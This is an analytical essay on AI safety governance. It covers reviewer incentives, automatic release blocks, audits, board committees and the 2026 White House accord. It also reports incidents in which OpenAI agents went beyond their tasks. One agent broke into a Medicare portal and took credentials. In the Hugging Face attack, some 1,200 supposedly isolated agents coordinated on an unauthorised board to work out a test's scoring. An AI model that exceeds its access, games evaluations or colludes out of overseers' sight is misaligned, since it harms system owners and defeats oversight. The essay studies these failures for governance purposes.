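Reviewers also need a reason to object. The Federal Reserve warns that the people who develop a model and the people who check that it works as intended can have conflicting incentives. Moving reviewers to another department doesn't fully solve this. Their colleagues will remember a good product that they delayed, and like ethicists they get little credit for the harm they prevent. A company could correct for this by rewarding reviewers for raising problems that turn out to be real, even if that becomes clear only after release, and by keeping the product team out of decisions about reviewers' pay.

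The regulators seem to agree that moving people around isn't enough, since they say good validation depends on rigour, not on how a bank arranges its departments. Validation usually comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI company that can't delay a launch could adopt the same rule.

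The new guidance is weaker than its reputation might suggest. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the guidance generally keeps effective challenge but gives banks less detail about how to carry out their duties. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers an ordinary credit model but not a chatbot that advises borrowers.

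The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. This is too narrow for AI safety because it leaves out harm to people outside the company, which a chief risk officer can overlook. An AI developer that adopts effective challenge should make clear that reviewers may also object on behalf of those people.

### Whether a failed test should block a release

A reviewer with expertise, standing and good incentives can still fail to persuade the company to stop a release. The company could agree beforehand that a failed test stops it automatically. OpenAI already does something like this internally, requiring Astra models to pass "blocking" tests of their behaviour before staff can use them widely. METR's template applies the idea to the whole assessment, so if the risk is unacceptable, the developer doesn't go ahead until further safeguards have reduced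 it.

An automatic block has advantages. People choose the threshold before they know whose launch it will delay, so they can think about the harm instead of the launch schedule. The reviewer doesn't have to be brave, because she only reports a number. The product team knows the requirement from the start and can plan for it.

The main objection is that the block's threshold contains a hidden value judgement. Suppose the company requires the hospital model to stop all 300 test attacks. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about 26% of the time. If the company allows one failure, more good models will pass, but so will more bad ones. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but deciding how many product delays to accept to prevent one attack on a hospital is a value judgement. Whoever picked the 300 has already made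 it, perhaps without noticing, and everybody else may mistake it for a technical fact.

Whoever chooses the tests also controls whether a model is blocked. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four biology tests it uses for its lower "High" level, because models may now score too well for the results to be informative. That is a sensible reason, but a company under pressure could also use it to drop a test that its next model was about to fail. OpenAI also says it won't accept a further decline in its ability to monitor its models "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that they behave well. It hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model has exceeded it.

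The objection is correct, but it applies equally to a company without thresholds. An executive who decides to launch after looking at the results is also weighing delay against harm, and she does it late, under pressure and often without writing down her reasons. A threshold at least gives critics a number to dispute. The policy specialist can word the threshold and the reviewer can say whether it is measurable, but a senior manager should sign it and include a sentence on how much harm it tolerates and to whom. The same manager should have to approve retiring a test.

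Automatic blocks make most sense where the test comes close to measuring the harm itself. If adding a two-year gap to a résumé lowers applicants' scores by more than the employer has agreed to tolerate, the program shouldn't run until somebody has fixed it. The protein test is a much weaker basis for a block, because its connection to a real weapon is uncertain and the experts found it hard to decide where to set the threshold. A high score on that test would be a good reason to stop and call in more reviewers. A system that passes either test shouldn't be released automatically, since a test covers only the failures that somebody thought to look for.

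## One release decision and one incident, role by role

### An invented case: the referral queue

Whoever decides on a release has to weigh test results, company rules and ethical objections together. In this invented case, a hospital group receives 2,000 letters a week from family doctors referring patients to specialists. Nurses read each letter and put the patient on an urgent or a routine list. They are a week behind, so a letter describing the early signs of a tumour may lie unread for days. The operations director wants an AI agent to read the letters and patient records overnight and reorder the whole queue by morning. A serious error would be to put someone who needs a specialist within days on the routine list, where the wait is four months.

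The technical reviewer ran the agent on 300 old referrals, and two senior doctors checked the results without finding a serious error. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, or 20 patients a week. In her report, she gives both figures and the version she tested. She also notes that all 300 referrals came from the group's largest hospital, which keeps the most complete records. She makes no recommendation about the release.

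Company policy permits one serious error in 1,000 referrals, which is two a week. The operations director says that zero errors in 300 is below that limit. The policy specialist finds that the rule doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the error rate observed in the test or to the highest rate consistent with the results. She advises using the highest rate, because otherwise a single error-free referral would be enough to pass. By that measure, the group hasn't met its own rule and would need about 3,000 error-free runs to meet it. She adds that the rule covers only errors that reach patients, so an error that a nurse catches in time doesn't count. She lists the group's legal duties as a deployer separately.

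The ethicist asks about patients with poorer records, such as recent immigrants, homeless people and anyone who often changes doctors. An agent may treat a missing test result as a sign that nothing is wrong. About 200 of the weekly referrals concern such patients, but only 30 of the 300 test referrals did. The agent made no errors on those 30, but its error rate for this group could still be almost 10%, or 19 of the 200 patients every week. Even if the agent met the company's limit, both of the permitted weekly errors could fall on this group, for an error rate of 1% among these patients, ten times the limit. The ethicist thinks the rule shouldn't allow that.

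The senior safety executive has four options.

**Refusing the release** means the agent harms nobody, but the nurses stay a week behind. The nurses also make mistakes, which the group has never counted. If they misplace one urgent patient in 200, that is ten a week, and an agent with an error rate of 0.3% would harm fewer people despite breaking the policy. This is a good reason to reconsider the limit once someone has measured both rates, but it doesn't justify ignoring the limit today.

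**Narrowing the use** would limit the agent to the 500 weekly referrals for things like hearing aids and varicose veins. The upper bound would fall from 20 errors a week to five, but the policy limits the error rate, and the upper bound on that would still be 1%. Narrowing would therefore satisfy the policy only if delays in those clinics are so rarely dangerous that few errors count as serious.

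**As a human check, a nurse could reread every referral** the agent puts on the routine list, about 1,200 a week. At two minutes each, that takes 40 hours, compared with 67 hours for reading all 2,000, so the check would use most of the time the agent saves. If she catches nine errors in ten, the upper bound falls to two a week, which just meets the policy. But nobody has tested whether she would catch that many. People who see a machine get hundreds of cases right tend to check less carefully, and an incomplete record may mislead the nurse as well as the agent. The reviewer could measure her catch rate by adding old urgent referrals to her list and counting how many she notices.

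**Test more.** The agent could sort real referrals for a few weeks while the nurses' lists still decide who is seen when. Three thousand referrals arrive in a week and a half, though doctors would have to check the results. A single serious error would raise the number of runs needed to about 4,750. Even a good agent, with a true serious error rate of 1 in 5,000, has a 45% chance of making at least one in 3,000 runs. The trial also has some immediate benefit, because a doctor can look at the letter the same day whenever the agent marks a patient as urgent and the nurses didn't.

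The executive refuses the release as proposed and orders the longer test. To show that the agent meets the limit for patients with poor records, the group would need about 3,000 such referrals, which would take 15 weeks to arrive. She therefore decides that if the test goes well, the agent will sort only referrals with full records and the nurses will keep the other 200. At the ethicist's request, the group will publish waiting times for those 200 separately, in case the nurses' list becomes slower. The executive signs a statement accepting up to one serious error in 1,000 referrals. If the operations director still objects, he can take the dispute to the chief executive, who can overrule her only in writing.

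| | Technical reviewer | Policy specialist | Ethicist | Senior safety executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How often does it fail, and how sure are we? | What does the rule require? | Is it fair to the people it affects? | Is it safe enough to run? |
| Output | Test report, including what she didn't test | Written interpretation, or new wording for the rule | Objections and conditions | Signed decision with reasons |
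| Decision authority | None over the release, unless a failed test blocks it automatically | None over the release | At most, to halt a use until a senior executive decides | To accept the risk, or to limit, delay or stop the system |
| Independence needed | From the people who built it | From lobbying and from the launch team | From the product budget | From sales and launch targets |
| Typical failure | Tests the easy cases and presents a clean result as proof of safety | Picks the convenient reading of a vague rule | Hears about the project too late | Takes the blame without having had the power to stop it |

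### Combining roles in a small company

A start-up with 15 employees that sells such an agent can't hire four people for these roles. One person can reasonably be both policy specialist and ethicist, since neither job includes the final decision. She may be slow to notice that a rule she wrote is unfair, so the company should also show it to someone the rule affects, such as a patient who recently waited to see a medical specialist.

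An ethicist can also do technical reviews if she has the skills. Someone who worries about patients with poor records is well placed to design a test of how well a system works for them. But she may neglect objections she can't measure, such as the objection to predicting the lowest salary an applicant would accept, which no error rate would have revealed.

Other combinations remove a check. An engineer who tests his own agent will look mainly for failures he has already thought of, and he has probably fixed those. A reviewer who also accepts the risk can stop testing as soon as she gets the answer she wants, and nobody else will know what she left out. A safety executive who also runs sales has a personal interest in every close decision.

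In a start-up, the founder usually runs sales and decides on releases, and this may be unavoidable. The company can still keep the testing separate by paying an outsider for a few days' work or by letting the hospital's doctors run the test and keep the raw results. If it can afford only one independent person, the technical reviewer is probably the best choice, because others can still find her report even if the founder ignores it.

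### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company sets tasks like this to teach its models to find and interpret published statistics. The model was experimental, for internal use, and did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

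The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal of another, Services Australia. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

In late November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct most of what happened, in Australian time:

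- **19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m.:** The agent gets into the portal. In California it is still 18 June, the date some reports give.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has documented the incident.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails an address where members of the public can report security flaws to Services Australia.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email during its daily check of the inbox.
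- **15 September:** The team confirms that the flaw exists.
- **About 19 September:** The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI for taking too long to reveal it.

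The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Apparently nobody knew about it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for 29 days without telling the agency, and the news took another nine days to travel through the government.

OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through old training and evaluation runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

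**Who could notify.** Services Australia hadn't detected the intrusion, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So from mid-August, OpenAI was probably the only organisation able to give the warning, though it apparently had no legal duty to. In CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that notifying was at their own discretion.

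Kwon said OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact, which would explain why they wrote to an inbox for security flaws rather than to a minister. The scale of the search may also have slowed them down. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old data.

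In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Unless OpenAI meant different things by the word, its late warning was wrong on a point that matters a good deal for securing a server, even though it had waited for more facts before sending it.

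OpenAI could have told the agency privately within two days and corrected the details later. Kwon accepted this at the hearing, saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". There is still a reasonable case for some delay, because a developer that reports every suspicion would overwhelm small IT teams with false alarms, and publicity about an unrepaired flaw helps attackers.

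By 12 August, the technical work had progressed enough for the security team to write the incident down. OpenAI seems to have lacked a rule on whom to tell and by when. In early September, after a different incident, it said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A policy specialist could have written a rule in an afternoon requiring notice within 48 hours, which would have meant telling Services Australia by 14 August. An ethicist might have asked what the company owed the portal's owners, but Chloé Bakalar, reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, had left in July.

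### What is not public

OpenAI does not seem to have said who decided to wait, who approved the email, or when its senior managers, including chief executive Sam Altman and Head of Preparedness Dylan Scandinaro, learned of the breach. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the formal notice. If Altman already knew of the breach, he had an obvious chance to mention it, but no published account seems to establish whether he knew. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he also declined to appear at the hearing.

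On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted them all, but it too withheld its full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. So outsiders know roughly when the news reached each government office, but almost nothing about how it moved through OpenAI.

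### The problem of many hands

Many people contributed to the incident. Somebody at OpenAI let an experimental model with reduced safeguards use the open internet, and somebody else set its task. The security team found the breach, someone decided to collect more facts, and someone chose the email address. At Services Australia, managers kept a vulnerable portal running, and others had staff check the inbox once a day. Most of them could probably say truthfully that the harm would have been avoided or smaller if somebody else had acted differently.

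When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). A common and simple answer is to blame whoever is at the top, but that person may not have known about the decision or been able to control it. Another is to blame the whole organisation, which makes no distinction between someone who caused the harm and someone who tried to prevent it. Thompson argued for judging people individually, by whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person should have known better.

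Kwon's testimony shows how an organisation can accept blame without any individual doing so. He said "we" wanted more facts and "people" were thinking of the breach as a technical situation. He may have had no part in the August decision. By Thompson's test, the engineer who set a harmless research question in June has a fairly good excuse. Whoever decided in August to wait has a weaker one, since that person knew about the breach and could presumably have sent an email. But nobody can apply the test properly without knowing who that person was and what their superiors had told them to do.

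Calling the agent "rogue", as Australia's government did, makes the problem worse. The word suggests that the software is to blame, although people chose its safeguards and its access to the internet.

The review suggests that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and do not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A court could then convict the company without finding out who made which decision. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that punishing companies is enough. He argues in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that they are almost too rich to fine and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

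Harsh penalties could also discourage companies from admitting breaches that nobody else has noticed. The review therefore recommends exploring legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses promptly, alongside compulsory reporting within a fixed time.

A company can avoid much of this confusion by deciding in advance who must notify the victims of an incident, and how quickly. That person needs the power to send the warning without waiting for the lawyers or the communications department, or they will be blamed for delays they couldn't prevent.

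### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person who had little control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, much of the public blame fell on the operators or pilots, although the design of the machines had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

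The staff who checked the inbox at Services Australia are in some danger of this, because the generic address and the daily check are easy to criticise. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) mentions both. But the email was unread for less than 36 hours, under 2% of the 92 days. The staff had no control over the agent, and they probably didn't decide how often to check the inbox. It is fair to hold their managers responsible for that schedule and for the flaw in the portal, but not for the 29 days when only OpenAI knew.

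The invented hospital group could create a crumple zone on purpose and even think of it as a safeguard. If it had chosen the human check, the nurse would confirm 1,200 routine referrals a week at two minutes each. Even if everything went as planned, she would miss up to two urgent patients a week. When one of them died, investigators would find her name next to the referral, but perhaps not the names of the people who chose the agent, set her pace and judged two errors a week acceptable.

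To protect the nurse, the group could let her slow the queue or switch off the agent when she can't keep up. It should also keep the safety executive's signed acceptance of the risk in the same file as her confirmations, so that anyone who looks up one finds the other.

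## Board committees, internal audit and outside evaluators

A senior safety executive can misjudge a risk, and the people who work for her are badly placed to tell her so. She may accept a risk because the tests covered only easy cases, or because she has already delayed two launches this year and doesn't want to argue for a third delay. So someone who doesn't report to her has to check her decisions. In finance and aviation, internal auditors who report to the board commonly do this. AI developers have been adding board committees and outside evaluators, whose powers vary widely.

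### The three lines model

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI developer could use the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 version of the three lines model.

The first line consists of the researchers who train a model and the managers who turn it into a product. They manage its risks as part of that work, for example by limiting who can use it. Final responsibility lies with the executive in charge of research or product development. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between two executives, since that can dilute it.

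The second line helps and challenges the first. Risk managers and lawyers draft policies, train staff and track counts, such as the number of incidents. A chief risk officer is responsible for the whole process.

The third line is internal audit, a team of employees that works independently of management and reports to the board. Internal auditors might hire a red team to see whether their colleagues overlooked a risk, or look for ways that someone could get around a company policy. Outside auditors do similar work but aren't one of the three lines.

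In the example of the frontier model that can write attacks on hospital software, the developers build a filter to block requests for such attacks. A risk manager asks why all the test requests were in English, and the developers promise to look into it. Eight months later, an internal auditor finds that they never did and tells the board.

Outside directors work part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An internal auditor gives them a source that those executives don't control. The directors can then act on what they learn, if necessary by replacing the chief executive.

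### Where the four roles belong

Schuett puts company lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for making sure that the company obeys the law, and in the second if they only write opinions for others to act on. The same test, whether someone makes decisions or only advises, helps to place the four roles.

| Role | Usual place | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reviewer | Second line, testing other people's work | First line if she helped build the system; third if she works for internal audit |
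| Policy specialist | Second line, drafting and explaining rules | First line if she has to make the product comply |
| Ethicist | Second line, advising on fairness | An independent ethics board can do some third-line work |
| Senior safety executive | Second line, challenging research and product | First line if she also builds safeguards or runs research |

By this test, the more power the safety executive has to accept risks and approve releases, the more she resembles the managers she is meant to challenge. She should keep that power, because without it she can only advise. But if she has the final say, somebody else needs to question how she uses it, and nobody in the second line can do that if they all work for her.

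Schuett was wary of giving second-line duties to safety, ethics and policy teams because they rarely considered themselves responsible for managing risk. He wrote this before Anthropic created its Responsible Scaling Officer, but his warning still applies to an ethicist who thinks her job ends once she has given her opinion.

### Teams that approve their own safeguards

A safety team that builds a filter and then approves it is working in two lines at once. Suppose six engineers design the hospital model's filter and write its test requests on the assumption that attackers will say plainly what they want. The filter stops every test request, and the team approves it. In the first week after release, someone splits an attack into twenty harmless-looking steps and gets all of them through. Nobody on the team was dishonest. Separate reviewers might have made the same assumption, but they would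 have had less reason to defend it.

This overlap exists at the two best-documented developers. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness who would both measure dangerous capabilities and design the safeguards against them. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, one of the posts to which Schuett assigns final responsibility in the first line of defense. As Responsible Scaling Officer, Kaplan also helps decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. Other employees at both companies review the evidence, which reduces the problem, but they work for the same leadership.

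It makes sense to involve a safeguard's builders in its review because they know where it is weak, and a reviewer who never talks to them will waste weeks rediscovering those weaknesses. The builders can explain the safeguard and suggest attacks on it while someone else decides whether to approve it. A company with only two safety teams could have each approve the other's work, though they may be too lenient with each other. Internal audit would then need to check how often each team rejects the other's work.

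### The charge that it produces paperwork

Critics say that the three lines model gives companies a false sense of security. Schuett quotes the banking scholars Davies and Zhivitskaya, who write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Other criticisms he lists are that people in the first line often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them, that their overseers may be too close to them or lack the expertise to challenge them, and that extra layers cost money and slow everyone down.

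The complaint about information seems the most serious for AI, because overseers may see only what the developers choose to show them. Suppose a new model has 100 serious flaws, and the developers, risk managers and auditors each find 80% of the remaining flaws when they investigate for themselves. After the developers' review, 20 flaws remain, then four after the risk managers' and about one after the auditors'. If the risk managers and auditors only read the developers' reports, 20 flaws remain even after all three groups have approved the model.

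Schuett replies that these are real shortcomings but don't discredit the whole model. Many safety measures look good on paper but fail in practice, and he considers internal auditors' role in finding them one of the best arguments for the model. Auditors can also find risks that nobody is managing because two teams each believe the other is doing it. OpenAI's delay in warning Services Australia about the Medicare breach looks like a related gap. An auditor who had walked the staff through a hypothetical breach would have asked who sends the warning and by when.

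The evidence can't settle the argument. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but passing an audit may make managers feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen. A Danish study did cover first-line and second-line practices, but it linked them to better financial results rather than to lower risk.

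Scandals at companies that used the three lines of defence model are weak evidence against it, as Schuett says, because those companies may have applied it badly. Its popularity is weak evidence in its favour, because companies copy each other. He concludes that developers should ask how to make the model work. This advice is sensible, but it makes the model hard to refute, since anyone can blame a failure on poor application.

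His reply shows that a good internal audit could expose empty paperwork. But he also cites research in which auditors arrived too late or sided with management, so it is unclear whether audits usually do. A developer could check by planting a known fault in a test version of a safeguard and recording which line of defense notices it and how long that takes.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

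In 2022, neither big technology companies nor smaller AI laboratories seemed to have adopted the three lines model. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised something similar. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed alongside President Donald Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

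The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw a change of direction from June, when Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine frontier models before release.

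The signed text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". These layers only roughly match the three lines.

| Layer in the accord | Nearest part of the three lines model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and deployment | First line | The accord lists particular dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems |
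| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems get fixed | Second line or internal audit | The team need not be independent of management |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Outside assurance, beyond the three lines | In Schuett's version it adds to internal audit and doesn't replace it |
| An independent committee of the board | The board | The committee must see that problems get fixed |

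The internal team's role would depend on whom it reports to. A team that reports to the board committee is close to internal audit, while one that reports to the head of research may only do quality control. Under the fourth layer, the committee receives reports from "internal and external auditors", but none of the other layers clearly creates internal auditors. A company could therefore meet every requirement of the accord even if no one inside it is independent of management.

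A more important limit is that the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a developer intends its filter to stop 90% of requests for attacks on hospitals, and it does. An auditor could truthfully report that the filter is operating as intended, even though one request in ten gets through. In the three lines model, the second line has to question whether 90% is good enough, and the board decides how much risk the company may take. The accord doesn't require anyone to set a limit on that risk, and none of its layers includes an explicit power to stop a release.

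Some banking scholars have proposed a fourth line made up of regulators and outside auditors, who would work closely with internal auditors. The accord includes the outside auditor but no regulator. The companies will meet regularly to set the standards their own auditors apply. They acknowledged that governments might later turn the four layers into law.

### What the signatories have agreed since

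Federal officials met representatives of the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays a White House statement on what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
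- By the same day, it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is keeping the accord.

The order is odd because an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standards to audit against until the end of January. Hiring early could be useful if the auditor identifies gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write them will later be judging her own work.

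The statement also assigns the internal team and the outside auditor to monitor "model safety". Monitoring a model means watching its daily behavior, while auditing means checking whether the people monitoring it do so properly. A company that hires one firm for both combines two of the accord's layers. The statement may just be loosely worded, and the contracts would show whether it is.

These dates are commitments, so they are evidence only that the companies have started organising. The wording about the board committee is the weakest of the three, even though a committee meeting costs less than an auditor or a new team.

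### Who counts as an auditor

The accord doesn't define who may carry out an independent assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open what independence requires and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

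Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. She recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, all of which would help firms like hers against cheaper competitors. EY, one of the large accounting firms, has a similar interest. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), written for EY, encourages boards to oversee AI more actively, and a more active board is likely to buy more assurance.

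Desai's main criticism still holds, because anyone can check it against the accord's text. Her examples are also convincing. An auditor may have helped design the controls under review, or may agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. If the auditor of the hospital model only checks that the filter records every request it blocks, the report can be favourable even though the auditor tried no attacks. A customer who sees "independently audited" will probably assume that the auditor tested the filter against hundreds of attacks.

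Desai also argues that assessing an AI developer requires both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls. She is probably right, although this argument also serves her firm's interests. An accountant may not notice that a model recognises when it is being tested, and a machine learning researcher may not think to ask who can change the test results after the evaluators leave. But Desai acknowledges that requiring large teams of both would make audits too expensive for small developers.

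At a minimum, an independent auditor should have had no part in designing the controls, should disclose her other business with the developer, and should list what she was not allowed to examine. The board committee should choose her and set her fee, because an auditor whom the safety executive can replace is in much the same position as the executive's own staff.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

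OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the four directors who led it included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

The committee now has much more power. OpenAI consists of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). Under terms published in October 2025 by Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, the committee belongs to the non-profit and may not move to the business. It can review how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. It can also require safeguards, including halting a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds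 would permit it.

That last power applies when every test result falls just below its threshold but the directors are still worried. The safety executive may have followed the framework correctly, and the committee doesn't have to show otherwise to stop the release.

On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must also disregard shareholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, the attorneys general who imposed this condition defined such questions to include everything the committee's members do and decide. So if the committee halts a profitable model, the directors can't properly object that the delay will cost shareholders money, though they may still disagree about what the mission requires.

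The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal before their release, one during a test and the other during a training task. The committee's authority to review development and require safeguards presumably lets it intervene at that stage too, but a director who wanted to stop a training run would have a less clear rule to cite. Public accounts of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't establish whether the committee ordered or even proposed any of them.

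In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation under two administrations. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He stressed that these are personal beliefs with no precise model behind them. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

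A director who believes this is unlikely to approve a release out of politeness, and he can tell when a technical answer is evasive. But he is only one member and can't read every test log, so he will depend on what OpenAI's staff bring him unless someone inside the company works for the committee. Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee would have to publish at least how often it has required changes to a release, since outsiders otherwise can't tell whether it never needed to intervene or was afraid to.

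### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can obtain information more easily than it can stop a launch. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. The company must also brief the trust regularly, which earlier versions of the policy did not formally require.

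This makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a friendly reviewer. If it proposes a firm that helped write the report, the trustees can refuse. They can also ask for a review when Kaplan and Amodei are satisfied with the report and the policy doesn't otherwise require one. A trustee who suspects that someone should check the risk assessment can do this without knowing whether it is wrong.

The scaling policy gives the trust a say over decisions that rely heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, but no general power to halt a release. An unfavourable outside review would therefore go back to the executives and the board. The trust has some influence over the board, but changing directors is too slow to stop a launch that is only days away.

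| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | How OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security | Regular briefings, the executives' decision on each Risk Report, internal criticism of the report, and any outside review it requests |
| What it can stop | Any release, even within the risk thresholds | A decision that relies heavily on competitors being as dangerous |
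| Who appoints it | The foundation's board, from its own directors | The trustees, under the arrangement announced in 2023 |

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would elect their successors, though it may have adjusted the details before it went public. OpenAI's foundation has no shareholders to elect its board, so its directors ordinarily choose new members themselves. Both arrangements keep investors from appointing the people who check the company, but a group that chooses its own members can become complacent. Christiano, one of the trust's first five members, has now served in both places.

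OpenAI's committee has more formal power than the trust because it can stop a model that everyone else has approved, but the trust has a better-defined right to outside reviews. A committee that hears only from management will seldom know when to halt a release, so OpenAI would gain more from copying that right than from adding another director.

### What outsiders have been able to see

The Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far of what an outside investigation can add. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July 2026. On 26 August, OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood, another outside research group, published theirs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

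METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

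METR could hardly have reached that conclusion from public information. It needed OpenAI's records of what the agents wrote to each other and how they reasoned. This deep access changed the explanation of the attack, which matters for prevention because locking away the answers would do little to stop agents trying to learn how the scorer works.

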